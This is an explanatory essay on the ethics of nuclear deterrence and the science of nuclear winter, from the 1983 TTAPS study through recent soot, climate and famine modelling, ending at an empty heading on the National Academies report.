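# Nuclear winter, self-destruction and the ethics of deterrence

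## What is nuclear deterrence, and what was in dispute before 1983?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear harm that outweighs anything the attacker could gain. Nuclear winter, a more recent idea, is the cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface by smoke that nuclear fires lift high into the atmosphere. In 1983, a group of American scientists calculated that smoke from a large nuclear war could chill much of the Northern Hemisphere, including the attacker's own country. If they were right, a government that launched a big enough attack would ruin its own country even if nobody fired back. How much this changes depends on what people already believed and disputed about deterrence.

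### The basic terms

Soviet leaders considering a surprise attack on the United States in the late 1960s would have worried mainly about a second strike, which is retaliation with the American weapons that survived. In the strict sense, a surprise attack is a first strike only if it is meant to prevent such retaliation by destroying most of the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them.

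Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, gave figures in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that show why such an attack looked hopeless. The United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on 41 submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry. A Soviet attack that destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons would still have left about 440. McNamara called this ability to absorb the worst attack and still destroy the attacker's society "assured destruction". It became mutual once both superpowers had it.

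Strategists distinguish counterforce attacks, on military forces, from countervalue attacks, on cities and industry. In his 1962 "No Cities" speech, McNamara said the aim in a nuclear war was to destroy the enemy's forces and spare the population. The speech caused a furor, and he soon played the idea down. In practice the two kinds of attack were hard to tell apart. Peter Rudolf, in *US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems*, describes the first integrated American war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in December 1960. It assigned 3,423 weapons to 3,729 targets in the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Eastern Europe. About four-fifths of the targets were military, yet estimates at the time were that around 220 million people would die within three days. Those estimates covered only the effects of blast, because fire and radiation were difficult to measure. Omitting fire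 would matter later because fires produce the smoke that could cause a nuclear winter.

Weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, and a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them early. This is a problem for counterforce, even though it sounds more humane than targeting cities. Missile defences raise the same worry, since they might stop a retaliatory strike already weakened by a first attack. In *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?*, the strategic historian Lawrence Freedman sums up the resulting orthodoxy with the deliberately perverse slogan "Killing cities good; killing weapons bad."

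The United States also promised to use nuclear weapons to defend its allies, which is known as extended deterrence. The Soviet Union and its allies had stronger conventional forces in Europe, and NATO, the Western alliance, kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. If Soviet tanks had crossed into West Germany and NATO had started to lose, an American president would have had to start a nuclear war to defend another country's territory, knowing that the Soviet Union might retaliate against American cities.

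### The credibility problem

A little notation helps here. Let *G* be what an attacker hopes to gain, *D* the damage that retaliation would do to the attacker, and *p* the chance, as the attacker sees it, that retaliation will come. Attacking is worthwhile only if

*G* > *p* × *D*.

Credibility is the *p* in this expression. McNamara insisted that the capability had to be real and that a potential aggressor had to believe the will to use it was unwavering. By the late 1960s nobody could seriously doubt *D*, and the remaining doubts were about *p*.

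If deterrence failed and Soviet warheads fell on the United States, the president would have to decide whether to fire back. Retaliation would be too late to prevent the attack, which was the purpose of the threat, and would bring nobody back to life. It would kill tens of millions of people, most of whom had no say in their government's decision, and invite the Soviet Union to fire whatever weapons it had kept in reserve. A president who considered only the consequences would find little reason to do it. Soviet leaders could reason this way in advance, and if they trusted the reasoning, *p* would fall to zero and the threat would not deter them, however large *D* was.

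A British government pamphlet had explained that deterrence held firm because it would be madness for either side to attack the other. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny argues that a country that threatens a nuclear attack is therefore threatening to do something it describes as mad. Its adversary must conclude that it is either mad or lying, and Kenny finds it unclear why either conclusion should guide the adversary's behaviour. He considers the reply that the madness lies in starting a nuclear war, which invites retaliation, and not in hitting back. He grants that hitting back may be slightly less mad, but thinks that a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack would gain nothing for itself by doing so.

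Extended deterrence was the harder case because the United States would have had to use nuclear weapons first. After the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity at the end of the 1960s, strategists worried more about what Rudolf calls self-deterrence, which means not using a weapon because of the harm that would bring on oneself.

Most answers before 1983 relied on the fact that *p* need not be large. If *D* is a hundred times *G*, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent makes the attack a bad bet. The American strategist Thomas Schelling accordingly described deterrence as a threat that leaves something to chance. As Sharon Weiner explains in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, the final decision is not wholly in the threatener's hands. Leaders can panic, orders can go astray and wars can escalate, so an attacker cannot count on leaders in Washington to decide calmly. McGeorge Bundy,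 who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, spoke of "existential" deterrence, which rests on what could happen rather than on what anyone has declared. Kenny accepts that this is how the fear works. Neither the Soviet Union nor the American president knew what the president would do.

American planners also tried to make the threat more believable by making it less terrible. A president who could order a small strike on military targets would no longer have to choose between surrender and national suicide. Critics objected that nobody could show how such a war would stay small. A president would have had at most about 30 minutes to respond to a missile attack on the United States. In Europe, Kenny notes, seven command organisations working in six languages controlled the shorter-range nuclear weapons, and some decisions would have had to be made within ten minutes. Joseph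 Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, calls the underlying difficulty the usability paradox. A weapon that nobody could imagine using would not deter, but every step that makes its use more plausible also makes it more likely. The most extreme idea in the debate was the doomsday machine, an imaginary device that would take the decision away from people.

The appeal to uncertainty is probably the best of these answers for an attack on the United States itself, since a president might well retaliate out of rage or confusion even if reason advised against it. It is less convincing for an attack on West Germany, because the president would have had more time to think and would still have had an intact country to lose.

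### The moral dispute of the early 1980s

These arguments reached a wide public at the start of the 1980s. A movement for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building new weapons, brought millions of people into the streets. Protesters in Western Europe tried to block the American Pershing II and cruise missiles that began arriving in late 1983. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, the philosopher Douglas Lackey points out that President Reagan had done little more about the missiles than reaffirm a Carter administration decision.

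Defenders of deterrence pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that the United States and the Soviet Union had never fought each other directly. Nye still holds that deterrence has contributed to the longest peace among great powers in four centuries. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Bundy considered it an unprovable assumption that peace in Europe had required nuclear weapons. Weiner attributes the record partly to luck. American hydrogen bombs accidentally fell over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and probably should have detonated. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a false warning of five incoming American missiles, and Weiner thinks another officer in his place would probably have started a war.

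Some defenders preferred to calculate expected harm. In the version Kenny sets out, nuclear war is ten times as bad as Soviet domination, deterrence carries a 1 percent risk of war, and disarming makes domination virtually certain. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 with deterrence and 1 × 1 = 1 without it, ten times as much. This result depends on the inputs, and if war is a hundred times as bad as domination, the two policies tie. Kenny himself objects that talk of a "risk of war" treats war like a storm or a flood, when one's own government would be among those fighting it.

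Critics objected that the calculation ignored how deterrence holds civilians hostage in the meantime. Soviet farmers and schoolchildren had never agreed to guarantee their government's good behaviour with their lives, and a threat to kill them treats them as a mere means of influencing their rulers. Western governments answered that they did not target civilians as such. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops consulted American officials about this for *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) and learned that the US war plan listed 60 military targets within Moscow alone. The officials also greatly weakened the governments' answer by agreeing that deaths in a substantial exchange would be almost indistinguishable from those in a deliberate attack on cities.

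Kenny argued that if an act is wrong in all circumstances, then intending to do it *if attacked* is also wrong. He conceded that a government's leaders might not have formed such an intention and might only be keeping the option open. But the missile crews could not treat the threat as a bluff. Deterrence needed thousands of servicemen who stood ready to massacre civilians on command, and Kenny, who thought the military profession an honourable one, believed this was what was really wrong with deterrence. Others were less sure that it is always wrong to threaten a wrong act, and Gregory Kavka built a set of paradoxes on the question in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987).

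The bishops took an uneasy middle position. They condemned any use of nuclear weapons against cities, even after an enemy had destroyed American ones, and could see no case in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. Yet they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance, as a stage on the way to disarmament, and called for an immediate, verifiable halt to new weapons by both superpowers. Cardinal Basil Hume, who took a similar line in Britain, admitted that it looked contradictory. It also raises the credibility problem again, because a government that announces it will never fire gives its adversary a reason to lower *p*.

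Unilateral disarmers thought that one side should give up its nuclear weapons whatever the other did. For some, this followed directly from the moral argument that if a policy is murderous, a country must drop it, even if doing so is dangerous. Others believed that disarming was also safer, or that even life under Soviet domination would be better than a nuclear war. Nye replies that one-sided steps could embolden an aggressor and leave a country "both red and dead".

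### Where the harm would come from

Defenders and critics of deterrence shared, mostly without noticing it, the assumption that an attacker comes to harm because the enemy fires back. McNamara promised "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor", by which he meant destruction by the surviving American arsenal. The Catholic bishops wrote of threats that would be suicidal to carry out, and they too defined deterrence by the retaliatory damage an attacker could expect. Kenny called even a carefully limited Western strike reckless folly because the Soviet Union stood ready to retaliate massively.

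The case for disarming rested on the same assumption, that an attacker suffers little if the other side does not retaliate. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, recalls comparing a two-sided nuclear war with a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States and finding the one-sided attack far less deadly, which implies this assumption. The concept of a first strike also depends on it, since the attacker is supposed to become safe by destroying the other side's weapons.

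Scientists had given some attention to the wider effects. In 1975 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency covered fallout, high-altitude dust and ozone damage in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, but noted that most research had dealt with the immediate harm to the country attacked. A National Academy of Sciences report of the same year found that nuclear war could do lasting damage to the global environment, according to a summary by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). These warnings seem to have made little difference to strategy. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) complained that some policymakers had dismissed talk of human extinction, or of a return to prehistoric population levels, as alarmist or irrelevant.

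In the expression above, all of the attacker's losses are multiplied by *p*. If the victim cannot or will not reply, they vanish. Smoke would add a loss of a different kind. Write *H* for the harm that an attacker's own strikes do to the attacker's climate and harvests, and the attack is worthwhile only if

*G* > *H* + *p* × *D*.

*H* depends on how much burns, how high the smoke rises and how long it stays there, not on a president's resolve or on whether any submarines survive.

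## What did the 1983 studies find?

Before 1982, most experts would have put *H*, the climatic harm an attacker would do to itself, close to zero. In 1975, a National Academy of Sciences panel compared a nuclear war with a large volcanic eruption, which cools the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), the panel judged that the effect on climate would probably stay within normal variation, though it did not rule out something more dramatic. A few people had wondered about the effect of smoke, but nobody had estimated it.

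### From twilight to winter

In 1982 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences asked two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, to review what a nuclear war would do to the air. Crutzen had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil, and he thought the 1975 panel had concentrated on dust and neglected smoke. Advisers to the academy's journal *Ambio* supplied the war scenario. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a review from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, puts the scenario at nearly 15,000 warheads and about 5,750 megatons. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

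Crutzen and Birks assumed that such a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest. They estimated, in a sentence quoted on the website AZ Quotes, that noon sunlight at the ground would fall by at least half, and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred. They suspected that burning cities and oil stocks might produce even more smoke, but did not calculate how much. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that Crutzen and Birks also did not comment on whether the smoke would cool or warm the ground. This omission mattered because smoke that absorbs sunlight also heats the air around it.

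*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) soon became known as TTAPS, after the surnames of five American scientists, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. Three of them had come to the subject through research on Mars. The Mariner 9 spacecraft reached the planet in 1971 during a dust storm that covered it, and the spacecraft's instruments showed that the dust warmed the upper air while the ground cooled. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) explains that he, Pollack and Toon then applied the same reasoning to volcanoes on Earth. Their results, generally a fraction of a degree of cooling, agreed well with measurements. The group was already reassessing the 1975 findings when they learned of Crutzen and Birks's work and added smoke to their calculations. The volcano results gave them some assurance about their treatment of dust, but they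 had no comparable test for the soot from a thousand burning cities.

### From the fireball to the harvest

The heat of a nuclear fireball starts fires, and the blast starts more in the buildings it wrecks. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, a later scientific assessment, puts the area of death and devastation at up to 500 square kilometres per megaton, about the size of a major city. Explosions in the air over cities produce mostly smoke, while explosions on the ground, which planners would use against missile silos, also throw up more than 100,000 tons of fine dust per megaton.

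How much smoke rises depends on four quantities, which the physicists Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter* (1985), set out for the TTAPS calculation:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes smoke × share of the smoke that escapes rain.

The group assumed that firestorms would burn everything in the inner 5 percent of each city, which held 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The rest of the city held 3 grams per square centimetre, half of which would burn. Only a few percent of burned material turns into smoke, and some of that falls straight back as "black rain" from the cloud that forms over a hot fire, as happened at Hiroshima. The group assumed that half the smoke from firestorms and a quarter of the smoke from ordinary city fires would be lost.

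In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan merged the last two quantities into one percentage, so readers can check the sum themselves. One gram per square centimetre is 10,000 metric tons per square kilometre. Inner cities covering 12,000 square kilometres, at 10 grams per square centimetre, therefore burn 1,200 million tons of material. If 1.1 percent of that rises as smoke, the smoke weighs about 13 million tons. Suburbs covering 230,000 square kilometres, at 1.5 grams, burn 3,450 million tons, and 3.6 percent of that is about 124 million. The total is about 137 million tons, or 137 teragrams (Tg). Forests added about 80 Tg, and smouldering fires brought the group's full figure to 225 Tg.

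Nine-tenths of the city smoke comes from the suburbs, where the assumptions are hardest to check. Levi and Rothman calculated that a burned area of this size would include nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. They thought this possible but very improbable, since it would probably require both alliances to burn each other's cities deliberately. When they varied every quantity across the range they found plausible, the total was between 4 and 318 Tg.

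The smoke then has to stay in the air. In the lower atmosphere, or troposphere, rain normally removes it within days or weeks. Fine particles that reach the stratosphere, above roughly 13 kilometres at these latitudes, can remain for more than a year. Smoke from city fires typically rises 1 to 7 kilometres, although the plume over Hamburg in the Second World War reached about 13. The TTAPS group therefore put most of the smoke in the troposphere and much of the fine dust in the stratosphere. In their results, the smoke causes the severe cold and the dust prolongs it.

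Surprisingly little smoke is enough to block the Sun. The light that gets through a layer is

*I* = *I*₀ × e^(−*τ* / cos *θ*),

where *I*₀ is the light that arrives at the top, *θ* is the Sun's angle from the vertical and *τ*, the optical depth, measures how opaque the layer is. The group assumed that each gram of smoke absorbs as much light as an opaque screen of 2 square metres. If 210 Tg spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, there is only about 0.8 grams above each square metre of ground, which gives *τ* ≈ 1.6. About a fifth of the light then gets through when the Sun is overhead, and about 4 percent when it stands 60 degrees from the vertical.

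Fine smoke cools the ground because it blocks incoming sunlight but lets most of the Earth's infrared heat escape. Levi and Rothman call this an inverse greenhouse effect and illustrate it with a deliberately crude calculation. In their example, the surface is at 30 °C without smoke. A smoke layer above the greenhouse gases lowers this to −39 °C, but the same layer below them lowers it only to 9 °C, because the gases trap the heat that the smoke gives off. The height the smoke reaches therefore affects how much it cools the surface, as well as how long it lasts.

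Crops fail long before the ground freezes. Sagan notes that a cooling of 1 °C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada. Two colleagues, David Pimentel and Mark Sorrells, told him that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States, even if every farm still had its fuel and machinery. Darkness would add to the damage, because many plants can barely photosynthesize enough to survive at a few percent of normal light. American cities held about a week's supply of food, and grain stored elsewhere would have been little use without transport.

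### The wars they modelled

The group ran several dozen imaginary wars. Three of them carried most of the later argument.

| War | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Particles | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 5,000 megatons | 10,400 | 20% | Smoke and dust | Land at about −25 °C, below freezing for months |
| Attack on military forces, 3,000 megatons | 2,250 | None | Dust only | Temporary cooling of roughly 10 °C |
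| Attack on city centres, 100 megatons | 1,000 | 100% | Smoke only | Cold and dark almost as severe as the baseline |

In the baseline war, average light across the hemisphere fell to a few percent of normal. Sagan thought it might be too dark to see in the target zone, even at midday, for more than a week. A case with 10,000 megatons and more pessimistic assumptions cut the light to about 0.1 percent of normal, too little for plants to photosynthesise at all.

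The 3,000-megaton war is a pure counterforce attack, which interests strategists most because it most resembles a first strike. The group made it artificially mild by assuming that nothing would burn, not even grass, and that each megaton would lift only 25,000 tons of fine dust into the upper atmosphere. Sagan thought that even this might ruin the American grain harvest once social breakdown and fallout had added to the cold, and that the fires of a real attack would make the loss likely. The cooling from dust alone is less certain than his curve suggests. In another TTAPS run without smoke, which Levi and Rothman describe, the temperature fell by at most 7 °C, though it was still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

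The 100-megaton war caused the most surprise, since it used less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals. It is also the weakest of the three. Levi and Rothman found that for this war the group had doubled the density of fuel and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and had more than doubled the share of burned material that became lasting smoke. Together these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold. The war produced some 135 Tg of smoke, about 60 percent as much as the baseline, but would have produced perhaps 15 Tg under the baseline's assumptions. Sagan's article in *Foreign Affairs* gives the higher smoke percentage in a note under a table. His *Parade* article presents the result without mentioning any change.

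### Where the threshold came from

Sagan reported that smoke released at nearly the same time would have only minor effects below a total of about 100 million tons, but that cooling quickly became severe above that amount. He gave about the same threshold for fine dust in the stratosphere. Levi and Rothman's account of the physics suggests one reason for such a threshold. A thin, low layer of smoke may warm the ground slightly, because it sends down extra infrared heat and slows the air currents that normally carry heat away.

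The 137 million tons from cities in the baseline war exceed this threshold by about a third. That margin is narrow, given that each input to the calculation could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Converting tons of smoke into a number of warheads was harder, because the number depends on where the warheads fall. Sagan first put the threshold at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 powerful ones on the ground at targets such as missile silos. When discussing policy, he gave a single range, "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads", which looks like a rounded compromise between the two. As a rough check, 1,000 megatons on urban and industrial targets in the baseline war produced 137 million tons of city smoke, so 100 million tons would take about 730 megatons. That is nearly 1,500 warheads of the half-megaton size Sagan considered typical, which is well within his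 range. The lower end is harder to defend, because it depends on the 100-megaton war and its raised assumptions.

Sagan called the threshold crude and said it applied only to a mix of warhead sizes similar to the existing one. He still used it to argue for deep cuts in the arsenals.

### The limits they admitted

In the abstract of *Nuclear winter*, the TTAPS group described their results as "necessarily imprecise". The main reason was their one-dimensional model, which represents the whole atmosphere as a single vertical column. Particles in the model could rise and fall, but no winds carried them sideways. The group therefore had to assume that the smoke immediately spread evenly over the hemisphere, whereas real smoke would have begun as separate patches with clear sky between them.

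The column also left out oceans, which store heat and keep nearby land mild. The group estimated that including them would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent on the coasts. Sagan mentioned a preliminary estimate that atmospheric circulation would also reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C. He left this correction out of his discussion of strategy to provide "a small margin of safety". That is a sensible way to decide how much risk to run, but it made the temperatures he used colder than his own best guess.

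Some omissions, however, may have led the group to underestimate how long the smoke would last. The model let rain clean the whole troposphere, although the upper part might be very dry. Sagan also expected warm, smoky air over cold ground to suppress the vertical mixing that helps remove particles.

Other scientists began to test the result with better models before the end of the year. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation, which included 150 Tg of smoke and an ocean. Their grid was extremely coarse, with only two layers of air, but land temperatures still fell far below freezing. An internal Livermore study from 1983, described in a National Security Archive text reposted by Portside (2024), predicted that at least 90 percent of the light would be lost and that land would cool by up to 30 °C. According to the Livermore review,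 the new teams had kept most of the original assumptions about how much smoke there would be. They had therefore confirmed that so much smoke would chill the continents, but not that a war would produce it.

### The biologists' paper

In the companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and 19 colleagues, most of them biologists and ecologists, assumed the cold and darkness would occur and examined what would survive. The paper grew out of an April 1983 meeting where about 40 biologists assessed the TTAPS conclusions. Ehrlich's group expected most tropical plants and animals to die out, along with most land vertebrates of the northern temperate regions. Tropical species are vulnerable because they live with almost no seasonal change in temperature. At sea, darkness would kill the microscopic plants on which fish ultimately depend. Once the smoke cleared, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, because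 nuclear fireballs make nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone.

The group thought that there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody could rule out human extinction. This was expert judgement about conditions that no one had observed. Sagan, who co-wrote the paper, admitted that nobody had tested the combined effects of cold, darkness, radiation and toxic smoke, even in an aquarium. The loss of northern harvests followed fairly directly from the predicted temperatures, but extinction required many further steps, and the biologists suggested it only as a possibility.

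### The public launch

Most Americans who heard of nuclear winter in 1983 heard of it before either paper was in print. Sagan's article appeared on October 30 in *Parade*, which went to more than 10 million people. The findings were presented at a conference in Washington over the next two days, and *Science* published both papers on December 23. In Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, a man named Porter who had worked on the story suggests that the invasion of Grenada helped with publicity, because reporters who had faced restrictions on covering it came home looking for something else to write about.

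Nearly 100 scientists had already examined the findings at a closed conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that April. But readers of *Parade* and most scientists could not look up the assumptions behind the 100-megaton war for almost two months.

The group openly wanted to promote arms control, and they had reason to expect a hostile reception. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that Pollack turned to Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. Sagan had contributed relatively little of the science, according to David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors, but he was by far the most famous of them. The public came to think of nuclear winter as his idea, and people often judged it by what they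 thought of him.

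## How well does the evidence hold up today?

The TTAPS calculation had no winds, oceans or seasons, so other scientists added those first. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), Scouras, Ice and Proper count eleven further full studies over the next eight years, from the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. Many found less drastic cooling than TTAPS, but most still found significant global effects.

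### From winter to autumn

Three-dimensional models gave milder results mainly because they included the warmth of the sea and the gaps between patches of smoke. Smoke does the most harm in summer, when there is more sunlight to block and crops are in the fields. For a summer war, modellers in the mid-1980s still found that land under dense smoke could cool by up to 35 °C within a week. They also found that sunlight heats the smoke and makes it rise, so smoke that starts in the lower atmosphere can climb into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and spread into the Southern Hemisphere.

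Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, drew the best-known conclusion in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in 1986. In their model, rain washed out smoke as the winds carried it, leaving summer temperatures more like autumn than winter, hence the phrase "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought human extinction extremely unlikely and doubted there was a sharp threshold of the kind Sagan had proposed. They did not dismiss nuclear winter, as the podcast Skeptoid points out, though people often cite the article as a refutation.

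Autumn temperatures in July would still ruin a harvest. Sagan's agricultural advisers thought that cooling well short of a real winter would end American wheat and corn production. The revision therefore weakened the case for extinction much more than the case that an attacker would go hungry.

Penner (1986) made a less famous criticism that was harder to answer. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* compared published estimates of the quantities that determine how much sunlight the smoke would block, and found that they varied enough to predict either minor or massive effects on climate. Better climate models could not solve this problem because it lay in their inputs. Thomas Malone later maintained in a letter to *The Scientist* that an international study by 300 scientists had resolved the issue in 1985, but this is hard to accept because Penner's paper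 came out the year after that study.

*Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported that the TTAPS team had lowered its estimates and now expected a smaller fall in temperature. Studies from the early 1990s, including the team's own, put the average cooling on land at 10 to 20 °C, at most about half the drop predicted for the 1983 baseline war. These studies used better models that covered longer periods and linked the atmosphere to the ocean. One of them predicted that the monsoons would collapse and that the sea would still be up to 5 °C colder 20 months after the war.

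### Smaller wars and longer winters

Research almost stopped after the Cold War. It resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the TTAPS group and their colleagues modelled a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 bombs over the other's cities. Each bomb had about the same yield as the Hiroshima bomb, 15 kilotons, and burned the same area, 13 square kilometres. The team estimated that 5 Tg of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In their climate model, this soot cooled the world by an average of 1.25 °C for years and reduced rain and snow by 10 percent.

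A hundred bombs burn 1,300 square kilometres, so 5 Tg of soot comes to nearly 4 kilograms per square metre of burned city. TTAPS had assumed about 1.1 kilograms per square metre for city centres. The new figure is more than three times as high, largely because the team estimated fuel from population, and South Asian cities are very crowded. It may be right, but much of the later dispute is about this number.

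The same group also reran the superpower war with 50 and 150 Tg of smoke. With 150 Tg, the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C on average and was still 4 °C colder after ten years. Precipitation fell by 45 percent. The cooling exceeded 20 °C over large areas of North America and 30 °C over much of Eurasia. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, quotes the group's observation that global cooling was no larger in the coldest part of the last ice age, 18,000 years ago. The winter lasted longer than in the 1980s studies because the new model extended 80 kilometres up, so smoke heated by sunlight could keep rising and took years to come down.

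Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a more detailed model, in which soot particles could stick together and fall out sooner. They found roughly 8 °C of cooling for about four years, followed by a somewhat faster recovery. Two quite different models thus give similar results for 150 Tg of soot, but this is not independent evidence for the 150 Tg figure itself, because Coupe's group assumed the same amount and placed it high in the atmosphere from the start. CamxRisk's *Nuclear Winter* (2024) traces the figure to the top of an earlier range of estimates.

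### From cold to famine

These climate papers did not estimate how many people would starve. In 2020, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran six crop models for the 5 Tg war and found that world maize production fell by 13 percent and wheat production by 11 percent over five years. Food stocks and trade could make up most of the first year's loss. But the cooling would last a decade, according to the press release in Engineering Evil's *A nuclear conflict anywhere on Earth would cause global crop crisis* (2020), and no country keeps stocks for that long. The losses were worst north of 30°N, which includes nearly all American farmland and all of Russia's.

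Lili Xia and colleagues went further in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022). They estimated how many people each country could still feed under six amounts of soot, including food from fisheries and livestock. Four of their cases appear below, with the average global cooling that related climate studies estimate for similar amounts of soot.

| War | Soot | Global cooling | Direct deaths | People left without food after two years |
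|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 1–2 °C | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 warheads of 15 kilotons | 16 Tg | About 2 °C | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | About 5 °C | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 7–8 °C | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

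For the last column, Xia's team assumed that all international trade stops and that each country gives a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, while everyone else starves. They also assumed that farmers do not switch crops or change their planting dates. These assumptions probably make the world total too high. However, ending trade is hardest on countries that import food, and the United States is a large exporter.

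For an attacker, the national figures matter more than the world total. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 Tg of soot, six other nuclear-armed countries at middle and high latitudes, including the United States and Russia, would lose between 30 and 86 percent of their calories from crops and fishing without having taken part in the war. India and Pakistan would lose less than 10 percent, because crops can still grow in the tropics and subtropics after several degrees of cooling. In the 150 Tg case, most countries would have too little food per person to keep people alive even at rest.

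The harm that smoke does to an attacker depends on how much burns and where the attacker grows its food. The usual description of nuclear winter as harm that rebounds on the attacker fits the United States and Russia far better than India and Pakistan.

Later work suggests that farmers could recover only part of the loss. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State University (2025) modelled maize under soot loads of up to 165 Tg and found that world production fell by about 80 percent in the worst case. Switching to varieties that mature in a short, cool season raised the harvest by around a tenth compared with no adaptation, but the seed would have to be stored in advance.

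### The Los Alamos challenge

In all these studies, the modellers assumed how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In a 2018 paper, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to calculate it. They simulated the effects of the 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan stage by stage, from the fireball and the spread of the fire to the rising plume and the global climate.

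They first placed 5 Tg of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, as earlier studies had done, and got a similar cooling. They then used the soot from their own simulated fires. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg, not far below the usual 5 Tg, but nearly all of it stayed under 12 kilometres, where rain and snow soon remove it. This led to slight cooling in the first few years, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter. A 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues had simulated the same war with the same climate model and found a cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C at its worst. According to Scouras and colleagues, the results differ because the soot rises to different heights in the two studies.

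Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos simulation was unrepresentative because it used the layout of an Atlanta suburb, which has far less to burn than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. More fuel produces more smoke and also carries it higher, because a hotter fire drives a stronger updraught. With enough fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and sends smoke up a single central column. The critics thought a firestorm likely in a crowded South Asian city, but none formed in the Los Alamos simulation.

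In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires and the climate with a chain of models similar to Reisner's. They also tested how the amount of fuel changed the height of the smoke. Their smoke rose higher and cooled the Earth more than the Los Alamos smoke, though the cooling did not last as long as Mills had found. The Los Alamos result therefore looks like one end of a range, and the Livermore results suggest that the climate effect of a real city fire depends heavily on how much there is to burn.

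Real fires provide some evidence too. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in western Canada reached the bottom of the stratosphere and then climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months, because sunlight heated the soot in it. Pengfei Yu and colleagues (2019) reproduced the climb in a model. This is good evidence that smoke keeps rising once it gets that high, but it does not show that smoke from a burning city would reach the stratosphere. Robock and Brian Zambri (2018) looked for cooling after the fire raids of 1945, which burned dozens of Japanese cities, but could not separate any effect from ordinary variation in the weather. They estimated that the raids had produced only about half a teragram of smoke over several months, so a clear signal would have been surprising.

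The historian Andrew Ross thinks institutional interests lie behind the disagreement. He argues that university scientists generally find severe effects, while the weapons laboratories, which would gain from an aggressive nuclear posture, play them down. He also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with civilian scientists, who learn of their work only from conferences and publications. That complaint is fair, but the split between universities and laboratories is less clear than he suggests. Livermore's 2020 study found larger effects than Los Alamos had, and an internal Livermore study in 1983 had predicted severe cooling. Foundations and disarmament groups have also paid for much of the recent university research, but researchers' funding and affiliations can't show how high the smoke from Karachi would rise.

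### The National Academies report

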